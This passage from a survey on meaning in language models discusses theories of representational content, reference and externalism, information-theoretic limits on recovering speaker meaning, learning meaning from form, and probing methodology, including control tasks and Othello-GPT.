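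Causal theories hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it, which would exclude gin if gin only rarely sets off the pattern. But a state can have a whole chain of normal causes. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, traces the chain that leads from the world into a model. Things in the world affect what people do, which in turn shapes their language. That language supplies the training data, and the data alter the weights that produce the activations. For example, water leads someone to write about it, the writing becomes tokens, and the tokens produce the pattern. All of these are normal causes, so a causal theory has to explain why the pattern represents the water and not the tokens, which are its more immediate cause. Human vision raises the same question, because water affects what we see by way of light reaching the eye, but that chain doesn't pass through another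 person's writing.

### What training selected the pattern to do

Teleological theories appeal to selection. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept our ancestors alive, and a failing heart still has that function. Similarly, a state could have the function of carrying information about water and sometimes fail to do so. The gin case would then be a malfunction. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply a theory like this to language models. As Rhee summarises it, an internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

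Some of the evidence would have to come from the model's training history, because the pattern must track water and training must have kept it for that reason. Researchers with saved copies of the model from different stages of training could check whether its predictions in texts about water improved as the pattern formed.

Even so, training on text rewards only giving a high probability to the next token. A pattern that tracked which words were likely to come up, such as "wet", "river" and "drink", would have earned the same reward. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that it is ambiguous what fixes the function of a model's internal states. Biologists usually derive a trait's function from natural selection, while an artefact's function is what its designers made it for. A language model has a training objective, but developers also keep the models that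 turn out to have useful abilities. The water pattern seems to be about words if the training objective fixes its function, but it is more plausibly about water if the developers' choices do, since people want a model that gets facts about water right.

Awkwardly, teleological theories also imply that if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as the trained network's, the resulting network's states would not be about anything, because it would have no history of selection. It would still answer every question about water just as the trained network does.

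### What the pattern brings about

According to use principles, the pattern represents water if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at water. To test this, researchers would intervene on the pattern, for example by amplifying it while the model writes about mountains and checking whether lakes start to appear in the text.

Inferential-role theories explain what a state is about by how it interacts with other states. The pattern would be about water because it leads to states for being liquid, being drinkable and freezing in the cold. This approach works better for abstract concepts. Chalmers thinks information principles work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition or democracy, which no detector could pick up. The evidence would be a map of the pattern's connections, but someone would have to decide which connections matter. If they all do, two models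 with slightly different associations can't share a concept of water, and a model loses its own concept after a little more training. And if only the connections matter, Putnam's permutation applies, because it leaves every relation among the states unchanged.

Interpretivist theories start from the whole system, as Davidson and Lewis did with their imagined speakers. They hold that a state has whatever content it receives in the best overall interpretation of the system's behaviour. The main evidence includes how the model answers questions about water and what it does if given control of a garden sprinkler. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model has beliefs about water. It is less useful for labelling the pattern, because the best interpretation might include those beliefs without showing which part of the network carries them, or whether any single part does.

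Chalmers observes that use theories often leave content indeterminate. The water pattern is an example. Amplifying it produces more sentences about water, which is consistent with the pattern representing water, a topic of conversation, or a set of words. The effects of a state in a pure text model end in more text, whereas an animal's state may lead it to walk to a river and drink actual water. The sprinkler would make a better test, since representing water and representing talk of water would call for different actions.

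According to Chalmers, theorists increasingly combine the two principles. In his own theory, something like information mostly determines what perceptions are about, and use mostly determines what thoughts are about. Combining the principles helps with the gin example. If the pattern appears for the gin story and the model then recommends a pint of gin after exercise, we have a reason to call this a mistake about water rather than a correct detection of "water or gin". But a model trained only on text has no perception to provide the informational part, so it remains unclear whether its pattern is about water or words.

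### Two identical networks

Most of these theories allow content to depend on things outside the system. This view is called externalism, and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that looks, tastes and behaves the same in everyday life. Nobody on either planet knows chemistry yet. People on Earth use "water" for H₂O, and people on Twin Earth use their word "water" for XYZ, although both groups believe the same things about the liquid in front of them. If an Earth traveller arrived on Twin Earth with a chemistry set, she could truthfully report that it had no water.

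Someone could object that "water" acquired its present meaning only when chemists worked out what water is made of. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the chemists discovered something about water without changing the word's meaning. That seems right, or at least it fits the way we talk about the discovery.

A person could not have an exact copy on Twin Earth, because human bodies are mostly water, but a neural network could. Suppose each planet has an archive of writing from before anyone discovered what water is made of, and the two archives match letter for letter. Engineers on each planet train a network on their archive, starting from the same random settings. The networks end up with the same weights and compute the same activations for every input. If externalism is true and applies to models, the pattern for "water" is about H₂O in one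 network and XYZ in the other. Even a complete inspection of both networks would not reveal the difference. This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, because there is a fact about what each pattern means, but it lies outside the network.

The argument also works without a difference in chemistry. If two hospitals each trained a copy of the same model on their own records, and those records happened to be word for word the same, "Ward 7" would refer to a different ward in each copy's output.

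One of the three ways Chalmers describes of dealing with this problem is to treat facts about the environment as evidence, along with the weights and activations. This works well in the hospital example because anyone can look up where a copy came from. It is harder when nobody knows in advance which facts matter, or when those facts are unavailable.

Alternatively, researchers can limit themselves to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states and would therefore be the same in both networks. Chalmers holds that every mental state has narrow content as well as "wide" content, which varies with the surroundings. Narrow content may well be enough to predict what a model will do, because the twin networks give the same output for the same input. But it is closer to a sense or an inferential role than to a reference, so a researcher who read it correctly still could not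 tell which liquid, or which ward, the model's words refer to.

As a compromise, Chalmers uses environmental facts where they are known and relatively narrow descriptions where they are not, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks this loses little explanatory power. But "clear" and "liquid" are words too, and an externalist will want to know what connects them to anything in the world. "Around here" is also a strange phrase to apply to a text model, unless it means wherever the people who wrote its training data lived.

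### Whether a model's words refer

Externalism is a problem for anyone who hopes to read reference from activations, but it also suggests a fairly quick argument that models' words do refer. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's only knowledge of Peano comes from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. Still, Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. He refers to Peano even though he has never met him and has no substantial true beliefs about him.

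According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke has joined a chain of uses that goes back to the man himself. A model trained on the same article receives the word with the same history. Bender and Koller's octopus cannot learn from form alone what "coconut" refers to, but Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer. Luke's case suggests that a speaker can use a word that refers to something without being able to recognise that thing.

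Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, which may require some intention to use words as the community does. They leave this open, and warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who refer to things without ever thinking about linguistic communities. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, so isolation does not rule out reference. But Izzy has ordinary human intentions, so his case does not settle whether a model has whatever else reference requires.

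Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model can use names to refer without the intention Kripke required of speakers. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this requirement. Koch argues that the requirement is there to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. People maintain that continuity by forming the intention when they learn the name and not deciding later to use it differently. Models maintain it by design, because developers build them to use words as the training texts do. Koch concludes that the names in a model's output refer to the same things as when we use them, even if the model has no mental states.

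This is ingenious, but training to predict text directly preserves patterns of words, and it preserves reference only to the extent that reference correlates with those patterns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who base their argument on models' lack of intentions, deny that deference can replace intentions. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green finds Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an account inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), accept that models are not members of our linguistic communities but argue that a model's words can still refer, because the model copies words from human text and combines them in ways that are sensitive to whether the text it learned from was intelligible.

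Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises the more basic objection that a word's history does not settle its reference even for people. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since there was never any XYZ on Earth, but not why it refers to H₂O and not oxygen, since oxygen was present whenever anyone used the word for water. Deferring to chemists doesn't easily solve this. Chemists use "water" loosely when they want a warm bath for a reaction and strictly when they are measuring isotopes, so we would need to explain which of their uses the rest of us defer to.

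Ostertag is right that history alone does not settle what a word refers to, a difficulty much like Quine's about whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. But the objection applies to everyone's words, so it does not show that models in particular fail to refer. Ostertag thinks the missing requirement is the speaker's intention, which Kripke included. Inferential role is another candidate. People treat water as something that pours and freezes at 0°C, which the oxygen in it does not do, so inferential role would exclude oxygen as the referent of "water", while history would exclude XYZ. Models' words have plenty of inferential role, so they could refer on an account that combines it with history.

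We learn little from this about the activation pattern. If Mandelkern and Linzen or Koch are right, the word "water" in a model's output refers to water because of where the training text came from, even if no single state inside the model represents water. Koch says he is concerned with what the words refer to, not with what the model means by them.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on inside speakers. According to Søgaard, Baggio and Murphy accept that chains of use may be the right account for some parts of speech but deny that they explain reference in general, and conclude that models have only inferential meaning. If meaning is internal, Twin Earth is no obstacle to interpretability and researchers are right to look for meaning inside the model, but they would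 find inferential roles there rather than reference.

Rhee thinks that when people refer to Paris, they draw on a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that converge on the city. Rhee therefore objects to the assumption, common in this debate, that reference simply links one word to one thing. Profiles vary between people, and context determines which parts are relevant, so a question about capitals involves different parts of a profile than a question about the Louvre. Models lack the memories and perceptions, but Rhee thinks they can acquire a derivative kind of profile from the traces that human profiles leave in language.

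Rhee also describes how this could happen in the arithmetic of training. At each step a model computes a score z for every token v and converts the scores into probabilities p. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, L, which depends on the scores as follows:

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1, if v is the token that came next

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v), for every other token

Suppose a model reads "She filled the kettle with" and gives "water" a probability of 0.6 and "gin" 0.1, and the next word in the text is "water". The gradient of the loss is −0.4 for the score of "water" and +0.1 for the score of "gin", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. Each example adjusts the score of one word relative to all the others, and over many examples the network learns the distinctions that writers make.

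This account plausibly explains how a model comes to separate Paris, France from Paris, Texas. It explains less well why the resulting profile is about a city rather than how people write about one. To explain that, Rhee relies on the causal route through human practice, so the account shares the difficulty causal theories have in determining which step in the causal chain the profile is about.

### Søgaard's map of the debate

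Søgaard identifies five standard positions on whether models have meaning of any kind. One of them treats chatbots, which are language models that developers have trained further for conversation, differently from plain language models. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that chatbots can refer to things because they learn from the people they talk to, and that plain language models cannot.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
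|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential meaning only | Yes | No | Baggio and Murphy |
| Reference from inside | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal organisation resembles that of the world | Pavlick |
| Reference from outside | Yes | Yes, through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Reference for chatbots | Yes | Only after learning from human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

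Søgaard suspects that people who hold the syntax-only view mostly agree with those who allow inferential meaning, but call the same abilities by a different name. Against the chatbot view, he imagines a language model already so good at conversation that the extra training changes none of its weights. On that view, the chatbot would refer and the original would not, although their weights are identical. He finds it absurd that, if people shared copies of both online, whether a copy understood language would depend on which file it came from.

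The two hospital models differ only in their history. It is absurd to conclude that they therefore differ in understanding, but less absurd to conclude that they differ in reference. A perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history, and that is enough to make it worthless. Similarly, it seems quite natural to say that the two models' words refer to different wards. An externalist who separates reference from understanding can accept Søgaard's example without much discomfort.

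His objection to chains of use is similar. Two models learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on a chance connection between Benny and doors. The words have the same history, but only the first model seems to have understood anything. If that history were enough for understanding, even a model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would understand. This is a strong objection to chains of use as a theory of understanding, and it gives researchers a reason to look inside the models, where the difference between the two would show up. Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that they were asking only about the reference of words.

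Søgaard himself defends a sixth position, that models have both inferential meaning and reference, and that reference depends on internal organisation as well as outside history. He suggests that colour words depend more on internal organisation and proper names more on outside history. If so, how much researchers can learn from activations will vary from word to word. They might learn much about what "red" refers to by studying how a model arranges its colours, but to learn what "Ward 7" refers to, they would have to find out whose records the model learned from.

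## How much of a speaker's meaning the words carry

What a speaker means by words on a given occasion is a separate question from what the words refer to. Cheng and Cotterell use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to derive a limit on how often anyone could recover this intended meaning from the words alone. The limit also applies to anything computed from the words, including a model's activations.

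### Uncertainty in bits

Cheng and Cotterell's account of a single turn in a conversation has four main variables. M is the meaning the speaker intends, and U is the utterance. C is the context, which covers everything apart from the current utterance, such as who is speaking, what is in view and what people said earlier. Z is a representation of the utterance, for example the activation a language model computes from it. The speaker and listener share the context, which affects both what the speaker wants to say and how they say it. The account leaves out cases where the two have different contexts and have to sort out a misunderstanding.

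Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among ten equally likely meanings has about 3.3. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone knows the utterance, and H(M|U,C) is what remains once they also know the context. The difference between them, I(M;C|U), is the information that the context adds to the words. So

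H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

Suppose that half the people who shout "Door!" have their arms full and want it opened, and the other half are sitting in a draught and want it shut. The word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about what the speaker means. Seeing the speaker removes that uncertainty, so H(M|U,C) is 0 and I(M;C|U) is 1 bit. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M|U,C) is generally small in real language, because people usually understand each other. If so, context resolves nearly all the uncertainty that the words leave.

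### From uncertainty to a ceiling on accuracy

Fano's inequality turns this remaining uncertainty into a limit on how often a guess can be right. Suppose a listener guesses the meaning from the utterance, and the guess is wrong with probability e. If we know the utterance and the guess, we could learn the true meaning in two steps. We first find out whether the guess was right, which involves at most H₂(e) bits, where

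H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the guess was wrong, we also have to find out which of the other meanings is the true one. With |M| possible meanings, this takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits, and it is necessary only in a fraction e of cases. Together, the steps have to account for all the uncertainty that the utterance left, so

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(|M| − 1)

The textbook-style proof in *Quantum information theory* has the same structure. Rearranging gives the ceiling on accuracy in Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem:

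1 − e ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(e)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Since e appears on both sides, we have to solve for it numerically. Suppose there are ten equally likely meanings and the words leave one bit of uncertainty. At an error rate of 13.5%, H₂(e) is about 0.57 and e log₂ 9 is about 0.135 × 3.17, or 0.43, so they add up to almost exactly one bit. A noticeably lower error rate would make the sum less than one bit, so no guesser can be right more than about 86% of the time.

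The best achievable accuracy may be much lower than the 86% ceiling. A guesser can reach that ceiling only if one meaning is always much more likely than the others and the other nine are equally likely. If the words instead always narrow the ten meanings to two equally likely ones, they also leave one bit of uncertainty, but the best guesser will be right only half the time.

The ceiling applies to every representation of the utterance because the representation can be computed from the utterance. Z therefore cannot contain information about the meaning that U lacks, and H(M|Z) is at least as large as H(M|U). This follows from the data processing inequality (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*). More training data can teach a model which meanings usually go with which words, and so bring its guesses closer to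 the ceiling. But if the model receives only the word "Door!", and half of such shouts mean "open it", no amount of training will let it judge whether the speaker meant that with better than 50% accuracy.

Some meanings, such as shades of colour, vary continuously, so demanding an exact match would be unreasonable. In their second theorem, Cheng and Cotterell count an estimate as correct if it is less than a distance ε from the intended meaning. To use Fano's inequality, they choose as many points as will fit at least 2ε apart, assign each meaning to its nearest point, and treat the task as identifying that point. They reason that an estimate within ε of the true meaning must have the same nearest point.

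That step is wrong for meanings near the boundary between two points. Suppose meanings lie on a line from 0 to 1, ε is 0.25, and the points are 0, 0.5 and 1. A meaning of 0.24 is nearest to 0 and an estimate of 0.26 is nearest to 0.5, although they are only 0.02 apart. Scarlett and Cevher avoid the problem by considering only cases where the unknown value is one of the separated points. The second theorem therefore doesn't hold in general as stated, and a good estimator could exceed its upper bound. The broader claim still holds, because the data processing inequality also covers continuous meanings.

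### Symbols, pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the ceiling on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten symbols each had a fixed meaning, and the other five could have any of the ten meanings, depending on the context. Across six languages, the share of utterances that used a fixed symbol rose from none to all. Small networks were trained on 10,000 pairs of utterances and meanings, without the contexts, and none beat the ceiling. Eight more languages, whose meanings were points in a square, gave a similar result.

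The first theorem is proven, so the networks were expected not to exceed its ceiling. The gap between that ceiling and the best achievable accuracy is more informative. In the language where 60% of utterances use a fixed symbol, the best possible guesser gets all of those right and a tenth of the rest, for an accuracy of 64%. The theorem's ceiling for the same language is about 80%.

The next test used Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can work out. For example, someone might ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?", without the "you". Cheng and Cotterell selected 904,996 lines from television subtitles that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2018) had collected for translation research in *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models*. Each line had exactly one pronoun, either written or dropped, and it was dropped in 20.3% of them. The task was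 to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker intended.

They used activations from six models with 2 billion to 14 billion weights, three that process only text (Qwen-2.5 14B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 2B) and three that also process images (Qwen-2.5 VL, LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3). For every layer, they trained small decoders on a sample of 50,000 lines to predict the pronoun from the activation at the last token, and they reported each model's best result. As a baseline, they copied the pronoun if the line had one and otherwise guessed "I", which was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. The vision-language models had no advantage, but they received only the subtitles and no images of the scene.

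A model could have scored above the Mandarin ceiling of 0.94 without contradicting the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell calculated the ceiling as if an utterance could take only thirteen forms, the twelve pronouns and a gap, but the models received the whole line, and its other words may give clues to the missing pronoun. The models barely beat the baseline, which suggests that short subtitles contain few such clues or that the decoders failed to extract them.

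Calling the answers the speakers' meanings is also a stretch. Wang and colleagues used software to fill in the dropped pronouns by matching each Chinese line with its English subtitle. It scored about 93% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. The "true" pronoun is therefore usually the one a translator chose. Even a correct pronoun is only a small part of what someone means, since "he" doesn't identify the man.

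For continuous meanings, Cheng and Cotterell used a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same three colour patches, and one describes a target patch so that the other can click on it. Cheng and Cotterell used 38,975 of the 46,994 released rounds, all ones in which the listener chose correctly. The models received only the message, such as "Darkish red", and the decoders estimated the target's position in a three-dimensional colour space scaled from 0 to 1 in each direction. At a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70. All six models stayed below the ceiling at every tolerance tested, from 0.01 to 0.75, although the ceiling was quite loose at the smallest tolerances.

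Because of the gap in the second theorem, 0.70 is better treated as an estimate of the maximum than as a proven one. It also depends on a classifier that Cheng and Cotterell trained on language-model activations to measure how much uncertainty the messages leave. A better classifier might give a lower measurement, which would raise the estimate.

The colour game does show how context contributes. One speaker described a greyish green patch as "drab green not the bluer one". A network that interpreted the message without seeing the three patches settled on a colour close to one of the other two, a brighter, yellowish green. A speaker looking at all three would be more likely to use "drab" for the greyish one. With the patches in view, human listeners in the test set chose correctly 91% of the time, and Monroe and colleagues' best model did so 87% of the time. These figures aren't directly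 comparable with 0.70, since choosing among three patches is much easier than locating a colour from scratch.

### A person would face the same ceiling

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on text without its context learn "provably impoverished representations" of intended meaning. They attribute the problem to training, but the upper limit on how much meaning a listener can recover depends on what the listener receives on a particular occasion. A native speaker of Mandarin who reads one subtitle on a slip of paper has the same limit as a language model, despite a lifetime of conversations. The theorem therefore distinguishes listeners who have only the utterance from those who also have the context, whether they are people or models.

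The theorem also treats the model as a listener trying to recover what somebody else meant. When a model produces a sentence, its activations depend on everything in its prompt and may contain information that the sentence leaves out. Suppose one prompt asks a model to play a woman carrying boxes and another asks it to take a vocabulary test, and it writes "Door!" both times. A reader who sees only the word cannot tell the two cases apart, but a researcher with the activations might. The ceiling therefore gives no reason to expect a model's internal states to reveal less about its meaning than its words do, and they could well reveal more.

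Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that they consider representation only in a weak sense. They ask whether a decoder can recover the meaning from an activation, and leave open whether the model uses that information. They lacked the resources to test models with more than 14 billion weights, and they think the best current models might come closer to the ceiling.

Most current models receive much more than one line of text. Suppose T is the part of the context that someone has written down and given to the model, such as the earlier conversation. We can then divide what context contributes into two parts:

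I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;C|U,T)

The written context supplies the first part, so the model is limited only by the second and by any ambiguity that would remain in full context. In the example with ten meanings, if the earlier text reduces the uncertainty from one bit to 0.2 bits, the ceiling rises from about 86% to about 98%. The Mandarin experiment doesn't show how much a long context helps in practice. Cheng and Cotterell suspect that viewers work out dropped pronouns from what they see on the screen and know about the characters, but the preceding lines of dialogue, which the models also didn't get, might be enough in many cases.

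A model may also fail to use the context it has. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) gave seven models the surrounding text for 3,607 dropped pronouns in 172 Chinese documents. When asked directly what a marked gap referred to, the models were right between 25% and 32% of the time, and they did worse on multiple-choice questions. In a smaller test judged by bilingual readers, they correctly translated between 35% and 44% of dropped pronouns into English. All seven did better at translating than at answering directly, so some of the failures may come from how the researchers asked the question. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. Still, if we assume that a Chinese reader could resolve most of these gaps from the same text, the text contained enough information for the models to do much better.

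### What a learner can work out from assertions

A limit on what a single utterance conveys doesn't settle how much a learner could find out about a language from an enormous collection of text. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied this question for formal languages, such as programming languages, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Bender and Koller had argued that nobody could learn what programs do from code alone, but programmers also write tests, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", and usually expect them to pass. These assertions give a learner indirect evidence about what expressions mean.

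Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with a generous version of this evidence. The learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given surrounding text. It must produce a representation of each expression using a finite number of these checks. A second program, which cannot make any checks, must then use the representations to determine whether two expressions have the same value in any given surrounding text. If this always works, the learner has emulated the language's meanings.

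They proved that it works for every strongly transparent language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the representation, so expressions with the same value always get the same number.

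This is an achievement for a learner with no access to anything outside the language, but the numbers show only which expressions match. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both received the number 417, we would know that they refer to the same thing, but not that it is Venus. Putnam's permutation could make both names refer to Mars without changing any of the learner's representations. Emulation in this sense captures part of an expression's inferential role but does not establish what the expression refers to.

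Emulation can be impossible when an expression's value depends on its surroundings. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which a program checks whether a number n is less than a hidden number, which may be infinite. The learner can test whether the check returns "true" for any n. Suppose it stops after testing numbers up to a million, and the result was always "true". The hidden number could be infinite or 1,000,001, and the learner's representation will be wrong in one of these cases. Like Kripke's quus, the rival reading agrees with all the evidence and differs only on larger numbers.

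Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there. Their example has limited practical force because it requires that n have no upper limit. If n could never exceed a million, a learner could find the point where the answers change with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time. A person who could ask only the same questions would also never identify a hidden number if it could be arbitrarily large.

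In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether real networks could learn in this way. They trained small models on hundreds of millions of pairs of logical formulas with the same truth value, such as "(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)", where T is true, F is false, ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". None of the training pairs equated a formula with T or F alone. A probe on the activations of a model built like GPT-2 could then tell, with 98.8% accuracy, whether two new formulas had the same truth value. With an untrained network, the probe did no better than chance. When Wu and colleagues changed the language so that a "not" in one place could flip the value of a T or F elsewhere, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

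The model succeeded only when its training data included a = a and b = b as well as a = b for each pair. Without these additions, it performed at chance. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary text rarely contains sentences like "Corgis are corgis". A second kind of model, trained to fill in blanks, got only 50.1% with the same kind of probe. So a transparent language makes it possible to learn these relations from text, but a particular network may not learn them, or may store them where a simple probe cannot find them.

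Wu and colleagues then tested existing models on English. Someone can want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if they don't know that he was the first. Swapping one phrase for the other can therefore change whether the sentence is true, even though both refer to the same man, which is Frege's point about sense. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" in "He speaks Lao" doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Wu and colleagues joined sentences of both kinds with "and", so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting a verb like "wants". On these longer sentences, probes on GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, scored 50.4% and 51.0%, about chance. The models performed better after further training on labelled examples, so the failure was not permanent.

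Text may contain evidence about meaning other than statements that two things are equal. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model of text could reveal which sentences entail which others if writers follow certain principles of good communication, such as not wasting words. Someone who has written "I have two dogs" has little reason to add "I have a dog", so a model could detect entailment partly from what writers leave out. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) applies a similar test to real models and finds that it detects entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Presumably real writers restate what they have already implied more often than the theory allows.

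## Decoding internal states and intervening on them

To find out what a model's activations contain, researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier like the one Wu and colleagues used to test whether a network had learned which formulas match. A successful probe shows that a researcher can recover some property from the activations. It takes more evidence to show that the model uses the property, and still more to show that the activations are about that property rather than something that always accompanies it.

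### How to train and test a probe

Suppose we want to know if a model tracks whether the door in a story is open. We collect a few thousand short stories and label each one "open" or "shut" according to the door's state at the end. We run the model on every story and save its activation from one layer, perhaps at the last mention of the door. Without running or changing the model again, we train the probe on most of the saved activations and their labels, then check how often it gives the right label for the stories we held out.

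The simplest probe is linear. It has one direction for each label and picks the label whose direction the activation points in furthest. If h is the activation and the rows of W are the directions, then

probabilities of the labels = softmax(Wh)

where softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right, with at least one hidden layer between the activation and the labels. It can find properties that depend on a combination of directions, but it can also do more of the work itself.

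A probe's accuracy of 90% may mean very little. If the door is open in 90% of the stories, a probe can score that well by always answering "open", without using the activations. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the words, so researchers often train a second probe on such a network for comparison.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used texts that did not state the information being probed for. One set described several beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them, but left out what each beaker contained afterwards. The models were BART and T5, two older language models that had been trained further to predict the next instruction. A linear probe used the activations at the opening description of a beaker to choose among statements about its final contents. Those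 activations can reflect later instructions because the probed part of each model processes the whole text at once.

The probe on T5 got 75.5% of beakers right, compared with 64.9% for a probe on an untrained network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker in a text right 14.3% of the time, while both comparisons scored below 1%. A second set of texts came from a simple adventure game with rooms, chests and keys. On these texts, the probe on T5 got 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects right, compared with 81.8% for always choosing the most common state, and it got the whole situation right 53.8% of the time.

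The activations therefore contained consequences of the text that no sentence in it states. Li, Nye and Andreas offered this as an empirical response to Bender and Koller, and it is a good response to the view that models trained on text only track which words go together. But it is part of the inferential role of "drain" that a drained beaker is empty, and nothing in the experiment connects the word "beaker" to actual beakers. The information was also less localized than one might expect. In the adventure game, a probe could read an object's state from mentions of a different object (93.2% correct) almost as accurately as from mentions of the object itself (94.6%).

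### When the probe does the learning

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same labels and used it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. No language model could have learned these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising its label.

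They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These results are for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its excellent score on parts of speech is therefore rather weak evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

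Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model got 74.48% of the random labels right. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide, but it does show that a probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the model.

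### Black and white, or mine and yours

With the board game Othello, researchers know exactly what there is to decode. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3 or F4. Its task was to predict a legal next move, and it received no information about the board, the discs or the rules.

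After training, the network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, barely better than the roughly 23.5% expected from recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest at random. A nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

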